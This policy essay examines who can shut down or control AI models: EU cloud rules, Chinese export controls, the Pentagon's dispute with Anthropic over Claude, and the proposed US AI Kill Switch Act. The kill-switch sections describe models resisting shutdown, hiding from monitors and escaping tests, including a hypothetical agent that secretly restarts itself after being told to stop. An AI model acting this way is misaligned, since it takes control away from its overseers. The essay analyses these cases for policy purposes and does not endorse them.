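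Each member state would have a year after the law took effect to identify public services that help to preserve "public order" and decide whether they need level 2, 3 or 4. All other public bodies would need at least level 1. Governments would have to consider health, among other sectors. If a public hospital in Lyon used a tool like Scout on an American cloud and France decided that it needed level 3, the hospital would have up to 12 months to move. Only private hospitals could generally choose whether to make such an assessment. But the Lyon hospital could buy an unapproved service in exceptional cases, for instance if no reasonable alternative existed or the cost would be disproportionate.

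The ownership rules would probably affect only a small part of the market. Virkkunen expects most public services to need levels 1 and 2, and the Commission's working assumption is that level 4 would cover about 1% of workloads. Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) that the law is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help a European industry grow. According to European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), other critics, mostly from outside the EU, call the proposal discriminatory. Both criticisms could be partly right, because the law might shut American companies out of a few sensitive contracts and leave the rest of the market unchanged.

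The proposal is not yet law. The Parliament's researchers listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November 2026. A week earlier, members of the European Parliament had backed its aims, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's own quality-control body, gave the supporting analysis a negative second opinion but concluded that the department in charge could proceed, according to the board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act*. Even after adoption, the hospital in Lyon might stay on its American cloud for another two years, one for assessments and one for moving.

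### American chips under a European service

Chavez objects to the law mainly because he thinks Washington's power comes from American technology, whoever owns the service that uses it. A European-owned cloud may still run on American chips, software and models and need American updates. He thinks Europe could spend years and billions of euros on ownership rules and remain exposed, while falling behind technologically.

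The Commission starts from the fact that a company under American control has to obey American orders, whatever it has promised its customers. In the draft law, it therefore dismisses the "sovereign" versions that cloud companies have launched for Europe, since foreign law still reaches them. Chavez concedes that ownership rules are one of the few tools Europe can use without Washington's cooperation.

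He is clearly right about chips, because the proposal's criteria don't cover hardware at any level. A level 4 service could run entirely on Nvidia chips. But the proposal goes further on software than his objection suggests. From level 2 upwards, a provider that uses foreign-owned software must block remote features that could disrupt the service, including during updates. It also needs a plan for replacing the software if a foreign government restricts it.

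It is less clear how these rules would treat an AI model. The draft takes its definition of software from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which refers to computer code, and a model's weights are numbers rather than code in the ordinary sense. If weights don't count as software, a provider might satisfy the software rules while relying on a model whose developer could refuse to supply the next version.

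Ownership also affects how quickly a cut-off would work. If an American company runs the hospital's service, it can revoke the hospital's credential the same evening. If a European company runs it on American chips it already owns, Washington can block new chips and perhaps updates, but the installed chips should keep working for years unless they contain a lock. That would give the hospital time to find a replacement, though not full independence. The European company might still drop the hospital for fear of American sanctions, as the Dutch provider ProcoliX reportedly did with the International Criminal Court.

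The wider package is meant to eventually reduce the dependence on chips. But the Commission also wants to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, and in the short term that would probably mean buying many more American chips.

The other course is to persuade Washington to limit its own power, as it did with GPS. The United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without the ability to do so. Removing an ability is a better assurance than promising not to use it, but Washington can't remove its power over cloud services in the same way, because that power comes from its laws. Chavez therefore wants Congress to eventually write the limits into law, since a new president can cancel an executive order on the first day. Europe can't count on Washington to limit itself, but a credible European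 alternative might make Washington more willing to negotiate.

### China's questions to Nvidia

Like American allies, China objects to a foreign off switch. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It asked Nvidia for an explanation and documents.

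Nvidia denied that its chips had any such features. David Reber, its chief security officer, then argued in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that hackers could use any hidden control they discovered. He compared such a control to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. He also cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws.

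The regulator published no evidence of a kill switch in the H20. China also had a commercial reason to raise doubts, since Chinese companies that avoided Nvidia might buy from Huawei instead, and the authorities later discouraged purchases of the H20. But the suspicion was not absurd, because members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act that May to stop smuggling. The bill proposed location checks that buyers could not easily inspect, which made Nvidia's denial harder to believe.

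China had already seen that Washington could cut off the supply of new chips without a switch inside them. In April 2025 the US government blocked sales of the H20 chip to China by requiring a licence, and it did not reverse the decision until July. The block could not affect chips already in Chinese data centres.

### China's own draft controls

China is preparing similar powers over its own technology. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs without a licence. The ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable and says one of its aims is to prevent misuse.

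In June, the United States restricted foreigners' access to hosted models. The Chinese draft leaves that access open and restricts deployment abroad. This is more convenient for foreign customers today, but it doesn't make them more independent. A hospital in Jakarta could keep sending questions to a model in China, and the vendor or the Chinese government could cut off its access at any time. The hospital could protect itself from a sudden cut-off by installing the model on its own machines, but if the model were restricted, the vendor would first need the Chinese government's approval.

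Indonesia would then have the same complaint about Beijing that France has about Washington. Europe has had somewhat similar influence abroad, since EU sanctions led Microsoft to cut off Nayara in India. Any state that hosts an important supplier can acquire this power, and states tend to object mainly when other states have it.

### Open weights as a national strategy

An open-weight model protects a country that depends on foreign AI better than any contract can, because nobody abroad can withdraw the country's copy. Reiners considers the Chinese model families Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi strong candidates. He thinks they perform about as well as American models and are much cheaper to run, and that Europe may find them irresistible despite its growing distrust of Chinese technology.

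How much capability a country gives up depends on the task. Rostoum expects Chinese systems to match Fable 5 within months. That delay matters little to a hospital that wants to search its records, and the Finnish test suggests that much smaller local models can already do a good part of that work. The delay matters far more in cybersecurity, where defenders using an older model may lose the time they need to make repairs if attackers get a newer one that finds new software flaws. Christakis therefore rejects the idea that Europe is "better off without these models", at least as immediate advice.

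A country that relies on open weights also gives up the vendor's ability to correct a dangerous defect everywhere at once. It could recover some of this ability by running the model centrally. Suppose a national health service hosted one open model for all its hospitals. If the model began to misreport drug doses, the service could withdraw it from every ward that evening, as a commercial vendor could. A public body that answers to the country's own courts and parliament would then control the off switch. A fault or bad decision at the service could still stop the tool in every hospital, so each hospital would need a fallback.

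The country would still depend on a supply of chips. It could keep using the chips it had, but it would need more as demand grew and replacements as old ones wore out. Few countries can make advanced AI chips themselves. It would also need engineers who could run and repair the system without the developer's help.

Another weakness is that a developer can publish one version's weights and keep the next version's private. The Chinese draft would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Existing copies would therefore be safe, but future releases might need some form of approval. A country without access to new versions could keep using the old one, but it would gradually fall behind, and the country would have to retrain it or find another source. Mistral also publishes the weights of some of its models, which gives European governments a source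 that neither Washington nor Beijing controls.

It probably makes sense for most countries to use the best hosted models for ordinary work and keep a tested open model ready on domestic machines. This costs money because the spare machines must be able to run essential services and staff must practise switching to them. In a cut-off, a hospital with this fallback would lose some quality but could keep working, and its government would have less reason to give in to a threat. The fallback would help much less for a national cybersecurity agency that needed the abilities of Mythos 5, which no open model can yet replace.

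## The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic's control over Claude

A government can fear a vendor's control even when the vendor is a domestic company and the model runs on the government's own systems. In March 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, excluded Anthropic as a supply chain risk. One of its stated reasons was that the company might disable Claude during a war. Anthropic produced evidence that it couldn't do this, and the Pentagon stopped arguing that it could. But the Pentagon kept the exclusion in place, and its lawyers turned to other ways a vendor can influence a model.

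### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target and launch a strike by itself.

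That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Dario Amodei told officials that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to include "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

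Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two laws. The Pentagon then gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude from their systems.

### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

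Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. He warned that the company could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt someone had crossed its red lines. On 17 March he told the San Francisco court that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

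Claude Gov, the version for national-security users, is customer-hosted. This fear would be sensible if Anthropic hosted the model, since Ukraine had already found that SpaceX could decide where Starlink worked. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, described the arrangement in a court declaration. After Anthropic gives a static copy of the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, it cannot access, alter, update or shut down that copy. To change Claude, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they allow anyone to use it. Anthropic also cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude. In April the company told the federal appeals court in Washington that it had no "kill switch" of any kind after deployment, according to Axios' *Anthropic*.

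The Pentagon offered no evidence against this. In his next declaration, a week after the one about a shutdown, Michael discussed only the risk from model updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They now argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version, with hidden changes reflecting the company's moral and policy judgments.

The evidence covered only Anthropic's powers. A contractor or cloud company that runs Claude for the Pentagon could presumably still stop the servers, and excluding Anthropic does not remove that risk.

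### What the static model costs in safety

Anthropic's commercial service has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores, so the company has no technical way to enforce its bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. If an agency broke them, Anthropic might first learn of it from the press, much as Microsoft learned from the *Guardian* how an Israeli intelligence unit was using its cloud.

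Defects are also harder to correct. Suppose Anthropic learned from another customer that Claude sometimes mistranslates "ambulance" as "troop carrier" in intercepted messages. On a hosted service, Anthropic could restore an earlier version within a day or so, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. With Claude Gov, it could only warn the Pentagon, train a replacement and wait for officials to test and install it. Analysts would keep relying on the wrong word until the Pentagon withdrew the model or told them to check its translations.

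The Pentagon itself can still switch Claude off, but its staff may not know about a defect or may not want to lose the model during an operation. The Pentagon could reduce the first problem by sending Anthropic incident reports with the secrets removed. Anthropic would then know more about how the model was failing without gaining any power to stop it.

These drawbacks may be worth accepting, because neither Anthropic's staff nor a hacker who breaks into Anthropic can turn off the installed copy during a battle. An army has more reason than most customers to want that protection.

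### The San Francisco rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. It sued over Section 3252, a defence procurement law, in the federal district court in San Francisco. Challenges under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the Section 3252 designation and the wider bans that Trump and Hegseth had announced. AEI, a Washington think tank, quotes her finding that the measures were probably "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", or punishment for constitutionally protected speech. She pointed out that under Hegseth's ban, a company that used Claude for a customer-service chatbot could not be a defence contractor.

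Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, reached the same result on nearly every claim. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She read this as covering hidden attacks, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on a contract term. She found no evidence that the company planned sabotage.

She also rejected the argument about future versions. Many technology suppliers could try to hide something in an update, and the Pentagon conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI model. The Pentagon also decides when to install a new version of Claude, so a possible defect in a later model gave it no reason to rush. It had produced no evidence that its tests would miss a hidden change.

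That last point supports Lin's legal conclusion more than it reassures a military user. OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in GPT-4o, even though it was not hidden. A change that appeared only in rare circumstances would be harder to find. But this worry applies to every AI vendor, so it is a poor reason to exclude only one.

Much of the ruling concerns the Pentagon's motives and procedure. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" when he announced the ban, and the memo complained about the company's conduct in the press. Regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the Pentagon used one by Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. By April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Lin concluded that the government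 had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand.

She did not order the Pentagon to use Claude, and Anthropic had not asked for that. Anthropic accepted in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) for the parallel case that the department may choose its own contractors. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought another model.

Joel Thayer, who filed a brief in Washington supporting the government, thinks Lin gave too little weight to the position of a commander who relies on the model. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that the vendor of an essential system creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason to choose a different vendor, but it doesn't explain why a contractor should have to drop Claude from unrelated civilian work. The government's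 lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth to order that.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

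At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that the dispute did not depend on a remote switch. "Forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time," he said, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The Pentagon would still have a model it found unpredictable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box". The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said Anthropic might also introduce new red lines later.

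On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a national-security risk. He gave three main reasons:

- Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing certain tasks.
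- Those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once.
- A dispute had arisen over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work as needed.

The first reason is how Anthropic designs the model. Anthropic has blocked some tasks outright, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution, meant to make the model weigh helpfulness against harm and respect privacy and political freedom. A static copy keeps this training, so Claude might refuse a soldier's request that conflicted with it even if nobody at Anthropic knew about the request or could intervene.

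The wording of the 2018 Act helped the government. Section 3252 requires an "adversary", but the Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design to deny or disrupt its use. On a broad reading, that could include a vendor that is not hostile but openly trains its model to refuse some requests. The same reading could cover nearly every major AI vendor, since nearly all of them train their models to refuse something. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

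The incidents behind the other two reasons also look less alarming in Lin's account. The refusals she describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the military operation to a software supplier, but the company did nothing to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. These incidents are weak evidence that Claude would fail in a war, though they don't show that it would obey every future order.

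The courts disagreed partly because they applied different definitions of supply-chain risk, but they also judged the same events differently. The majority in Washington found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. It also thought the process was fair enough because Anthropic got prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards. Lin had found that the exclusion was retaliatory and that the failure to hear Anthropic first was unjustified.

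Judge Karen Henderson, who had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing, dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk. This is probably a mistake for "did not", because the majority upheld the designation on the ground that Anthropic did.

After these rulings, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them. Lin ruled against the attempt to stop contractors from using Claude for anything else.

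On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider the case, if necessary with all its judges. The company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, also thinks the decision widens the range of conduct that can make a supplier a risk. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, noting that it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

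### Control without a switch

Anthropic had given up the remote switch, but it still trained the model, produced new versions and set the terms of use. The courts treated these forms of control quite differently.

| Means of control | What Anthropic could do | Lin in San Francisco | Majority in Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote switch | Nothing, once it had delivered the model | The Pentagon's fear was unfounded | Does not list it among its main reasons |
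| Training | Build in values and refusals before delivery | Claude is no riskier than other opaque models | A main reason to uphold the exclusion |
| New versions | Train them, but not install them | The Pentagon can test and reject them | The ruling covers Claude's "continued integration", which would include later versions |
| Contract terms | Forbid two uses, without being able to enforce the ban | An open bargaining position is not sabotage | The refusal to change them led to the exclusion, and a dispute over them added to the uncertainty |

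Training and contract terms were decisive for the majority in Washington. Lin thought none of the four justified the designation. Her decision depended more on the government's motives, its procedure and the requirement of an adversary.

A buyer has to deal with each of these separately. It can remove the switch by taking a static copy, control updates by testing each new version before replacing the old one, and negotiate the contract terms. But winning the argument over "any lawful use" would not have removed the restrictions trained into Claude. The Pentagon's lawyers admitted as much when they wrote that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this to mean that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have spared Anthropic the designation.

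Training is the hardest part for a customer to control, because it affects everything the model does and nobody can read its full effects from the weights. An army could test Claude on thousands of realistic orders to learn how often it refuses them, but it would still not know how Claude would respond to an order unlike any in the test. Buying from a vendor that accepts every lawful use would not solve this problem, because that vendor's model may also refuse or fail unexpectedly.

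The buyer of an open-weight model can retrain it to remove refusals it doesn't want. The buyer could also remove refusals that protect people, and its engineers might introduce new faults. Retraining would let a defence ministry replace the original developer's judgment about how the model should behave in a war with its own, which everyone else would then have to trust.

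## Laws that would require AI developers to keep a shutdown capability

The Pentagon treated a vendor's supposed ability to switch off a model as a danger, but some members of Congress want to make it mandatory. On 23 July 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). The bill would require the largest AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to shut the models down.

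The sponsors of a bill to require an AI kill switch argue that no American law requires developers to be able to intervene when their models misbehave. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cites the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models that month and the June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". Lieu wants the government to have clear authority and a clear process for such cases. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, compares shutdown controls to a car's brakes and expects developers who have them to win customers in riskier markets. His prediction is plausible for hospitals worried about wrong drug doses, but less so for foreign ministries worried about U.S. government interference.

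Vendors of hosted models can already shut them down, so requiring vendors to keep that ability would change little at first. The government's power to give orders would be the bigger change.

### Which companies and models the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to a company that operates a covered model, or a system built on one, and offers that technology to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in total from the technology in the previous calendar year. A model is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices.

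Both a model's developer and a cloud company that resells the model could meet these conditions. Duke would not, because it offers Scout to its own staff and earns far less than that sum from it.

The revenue test may have a serious gap. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so it earned nothing from that model in 2025. If "such technology" means the particular model, the law would not have applied to Fable 5 until 2027, and new models would usually be exempt until the year after their release. A regulator could instead count revenue from all of a company's large models together. The bill requires the department to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so the department could settle by rule which revenue counts. The cost test will also need updating, since a training run that costs $100 million today will cost less when computing gets cheaper.

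The department would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which would write the detailed rules. Each company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the model down completely. The department would also have to consider a graduated response, an idea the bill shares with *Deployment Corrections*. The bill's list of measures runs from throttling to full shutdown and includes moving a dependent operation to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. The department could choose not to require the milder measures.

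### What counts as an incident

The department could give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. The bill lists four kinds:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
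- The model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Someone loses control of the model, meaning that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Only the rule on deaths and damage sets a minimum level of harm. If a coding agent deleted a file meant to stop it, that would arguably be a covered incident even if nobody lost anything, and the company would have to report it within 15 days. If a model misreported drug doses and killed nine patients, that might not be a covered incident. The vendor could still withdraw the model voluntarily, but the department couldn't order it to.

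The bill's emergency power also applies only after an incident has happened, which is a stricter condition than some of its supporters suggest. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a power to act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk" of catastrophe. The bill refers to credible risk only in the graduated framework that the department must consider for its rules.

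### A jailbreak, a defiant agent and a model nobody hosts

The bill would probably not have allowed the June 2026 order against Fable 5. The jailbroken model did what Amazon's researchers asked. It did not resist a shutdown or hide anything from a monitor, and nobody reported deaths or large losses. An official could argue that the model was pursuing a goal Anthropic had not intended only by stretching the definition to cover almost every jailbreak. The researchers' work also looks like structured testing, which the bill excludes. If criminals had used the technique to cause $100 million of damage, the department would have had a much better case, but only after the damage had occurred.

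An agent that resists a lawful shutdown is the clearest case for an order. Suppose a hosted agent manages drug purchases for a group of hospitals. A manager tells it to stop, and it creates a hidden task that restarts it an hour later. This is interference with a shutdown instruction, and probably concealment too. The department could order the vendor to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. If the problem affected one account, suspending that account should be enough. If many customers' agents were doing the same thing, the department could justify stopping the model for everyone. The hospitals would still have to cancel any purchases the agent had already made.

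The department could not order anyone to stop an open-weight model that no company hosts. The bill doesn't cover people who run copies on their own machines, because they do not offer the model to others as a service or earn $500 million from it. A developer that only publishes weights probably isn't offering a "hosted service" or anything similar, and the bill exempts anyone who provides a model solely for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A developer that also ran a large commercial service could shut down that service, but not the downloaded copies.

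CISA could try to close this gap, because the bill tells the department to consider how companies release their weights when it updates the definitions. But if the rules required the ability to stop every copy, developers could comply only by not publishing their weights. Congress should decide openly whether it wants that result. When Lieu urged Congress in August to pass the bill that year, he pointed to hacks by "advanced closed-weight models" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

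Lieu's office also presents the bill as an answer to OpenAI's July incident, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The bill might still apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale. The bill defines red-teaming, a kind of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs when they reached Hugging Face's servers. The bill is much less likely to apply to the unreleased research model, because OpenAI didn't offer it to anyone.

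### From the order to the appeal

To order the pharmacy agent's vendor to shut down the whole model, the department must first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but it doesn't need their agreement. The vendor must comply as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and records of what the model did, notify users to the extent practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The department must then verify this, for instance through an audit or inspection, and report to Congress.

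The vendor has 48 hours, until six on Sunday evening, to ask the department to reconsider. The request does not suspend the order. The department then has five days to reply, which run until six on the following Friday if the vendor files at the last moment. If it doesn't reply, the bill treats the request as refused. A mistaken order could therefore stay in force for a week before this stage ends.

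The vendor can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order if it files within 60 days. That court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, so a vendor could not count on it to question officials' judgment about national security. The bill does not suspend the order during the case either, although the vendor could presumably ask the judges to suspend it.

Companies that break the rules could face penalties of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for breaches of the emergency provisions, such as defying an order. The department would first have to give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A company that only just met the $500 million threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so the higher penalty would be ruinous. A company that earned $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, might be able to afford several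 days of defiance, but it would also risk a lawsuit from the Attorney General.

Under a puzzling exception in the bill, a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, the exception could let a vendor whose off switch failed during an emergency avoid any penalty by repairing it a month later. The bill doesn't expressly require companies to test their switches beforehand, though testing would be the best way to find such defects.

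It also has no rule for ending an order. The vendor doesn't know what it must repair to get its model back, and the order has no expiry date. Anthropic was in a similar position in June, when senior executives had to negotiate the models' return with a cabinet secretary.

### Hospitals and users abroad

TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the bill raises concerns about continuity for businesses that depend on the models. The bill gives these businesses some protection, since the department must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, and any order must be proportionate. Users should also learn about an order and how much it might affect them.

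But the notice can come after the shutdown. If the vendor of the model behind Scout received an order at night, Duke might learn of it when doctors' searches began to fail. The bill doesn't guarantee Duke a backup, compensation or any minimum service. Under the bill, only the vendor can petition the department or go to the appeals court, and a vendor eager to regain the government's favour might choose not to.

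The bill contains no special rules for foreign users. Unlike the June letter, it doesn't order companies to cut them off, and the duty to notify users applies regardless of nationality. But an order to shut down a hosted model would stop it in Lyon as well as in North Carolina, and the bill creates no duty to consult the French government.

### The doubts of Klaassen and Frazier

Klaassen and Frazier found three things unclear in proposals for kill switches. Of these, H.R. 9917 deals best with who would use the switch, because it names the official who decides and the officials that person must consult. One could still object to giving the decision to a political appointee. The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, has experience evaluating frontier models, but the bill gives it no role of its own.

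The bill is less specific about what an order would shut down. An order could cover one account or every user of a model, and the bill's only guidance on scope is the word "proportionate". Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that officials first identify where an incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, and who controls that measure. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking the account or its internet address may be enough. If an agent has escaped to other companies' machines, several of those companies may need to act. The bill's orders go only to the covered company, which may no longer control the machines where the agent is running.

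A Washington Examiner op-ed on H.R. 9917, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), begins with an extreme version of this problem, in which a rogue AI has locked its operators out by changing the passwords on its servers. Fines would not help a company in that position, and someone might have to cut the power. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do this fast enough today. Officials might also struggle to find the right building, and in two recent events data centres kept running on backup power after losing their connection to the grid. The paper criticises current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. That is only partly fair to H.R. 9917, which requires a working switch and a check that the company used it,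 but has no plan for a switch that fails.

Klaassen and Frazier's doubt about justification is the hardest to answer. The Secretary of Homeland Security must "determine" that an incident has occurred, but the bill sets no standard of proof and requires no independent technical assessment. It may be impossible to tell within a few hours whether an agent concealed its intentions or merely failed to record an action. A strict standard would delay a justified shutdown, so there is a case for letting officials act on weak evidence at first and then requiring better evidence to keep the model off. The bill requires a report to Congress after an order, but it sets no deadline and doesn't require the report to include the evidence.

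Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November 2026. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. If that doesn't happen, someone will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Its prospects may be better there, because Democrats will control the House and have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post in the chamber.

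### California's "full shutdown" clause

California's legislature passed a similar requirement in 2024. Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. It would also have had to state in writing beforehand when it would do so, and to consider any risk to critical infrastructure when shutting a model down.

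The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of the model and the operation of all copies and modified versions *controlled by the developer*. The final wording largely answered supporters of open models, who had objected that an earlier draft seemed to make developers responsible for copies they couldn't reach. Under this wording, the clause could not stop a dangerous copy on somebody else's computer, though operators of large computing clusters would have needed a way to cut off customers who used their machines to train or run models.

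Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it singled out models for their size and cost without considering whether people used them in risky settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. H.R. 9917 is open to the same criticism. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to keep a shutdown capability. Newsom has since become more open to the idea. In September 2026 he issued an executive order to advance the creation of a kill switch. Feldgoise and colleagues list the order among several recent proposals.

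### Recalls under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats AI systems partly as products, and it borrows the terms "recall" and "withdrawal" from product-safety law. Which term applies depends on whether deployers already have the system. If a vendor disabled a defective hosted tool that a hospital was already using, that would be a recall. Stopping a distributor from supplying the tool to other hospitals would be a withdrawal.

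Article 20 requires the provider of a high-risk system that breaks the Act's rules to correct or recall it, and to tell its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities. The duty to act doesn't depend on a government order or a threshold of ten deaths. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

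Article 14 of the Act also requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe halt. These overseers normally work for the deployer, so a hospital using a high-risk system could stop it without calling the vendor. The requirement does not give the vendor any power to stop the hospital's system. It will take effect on the same dates as the duty to recall.

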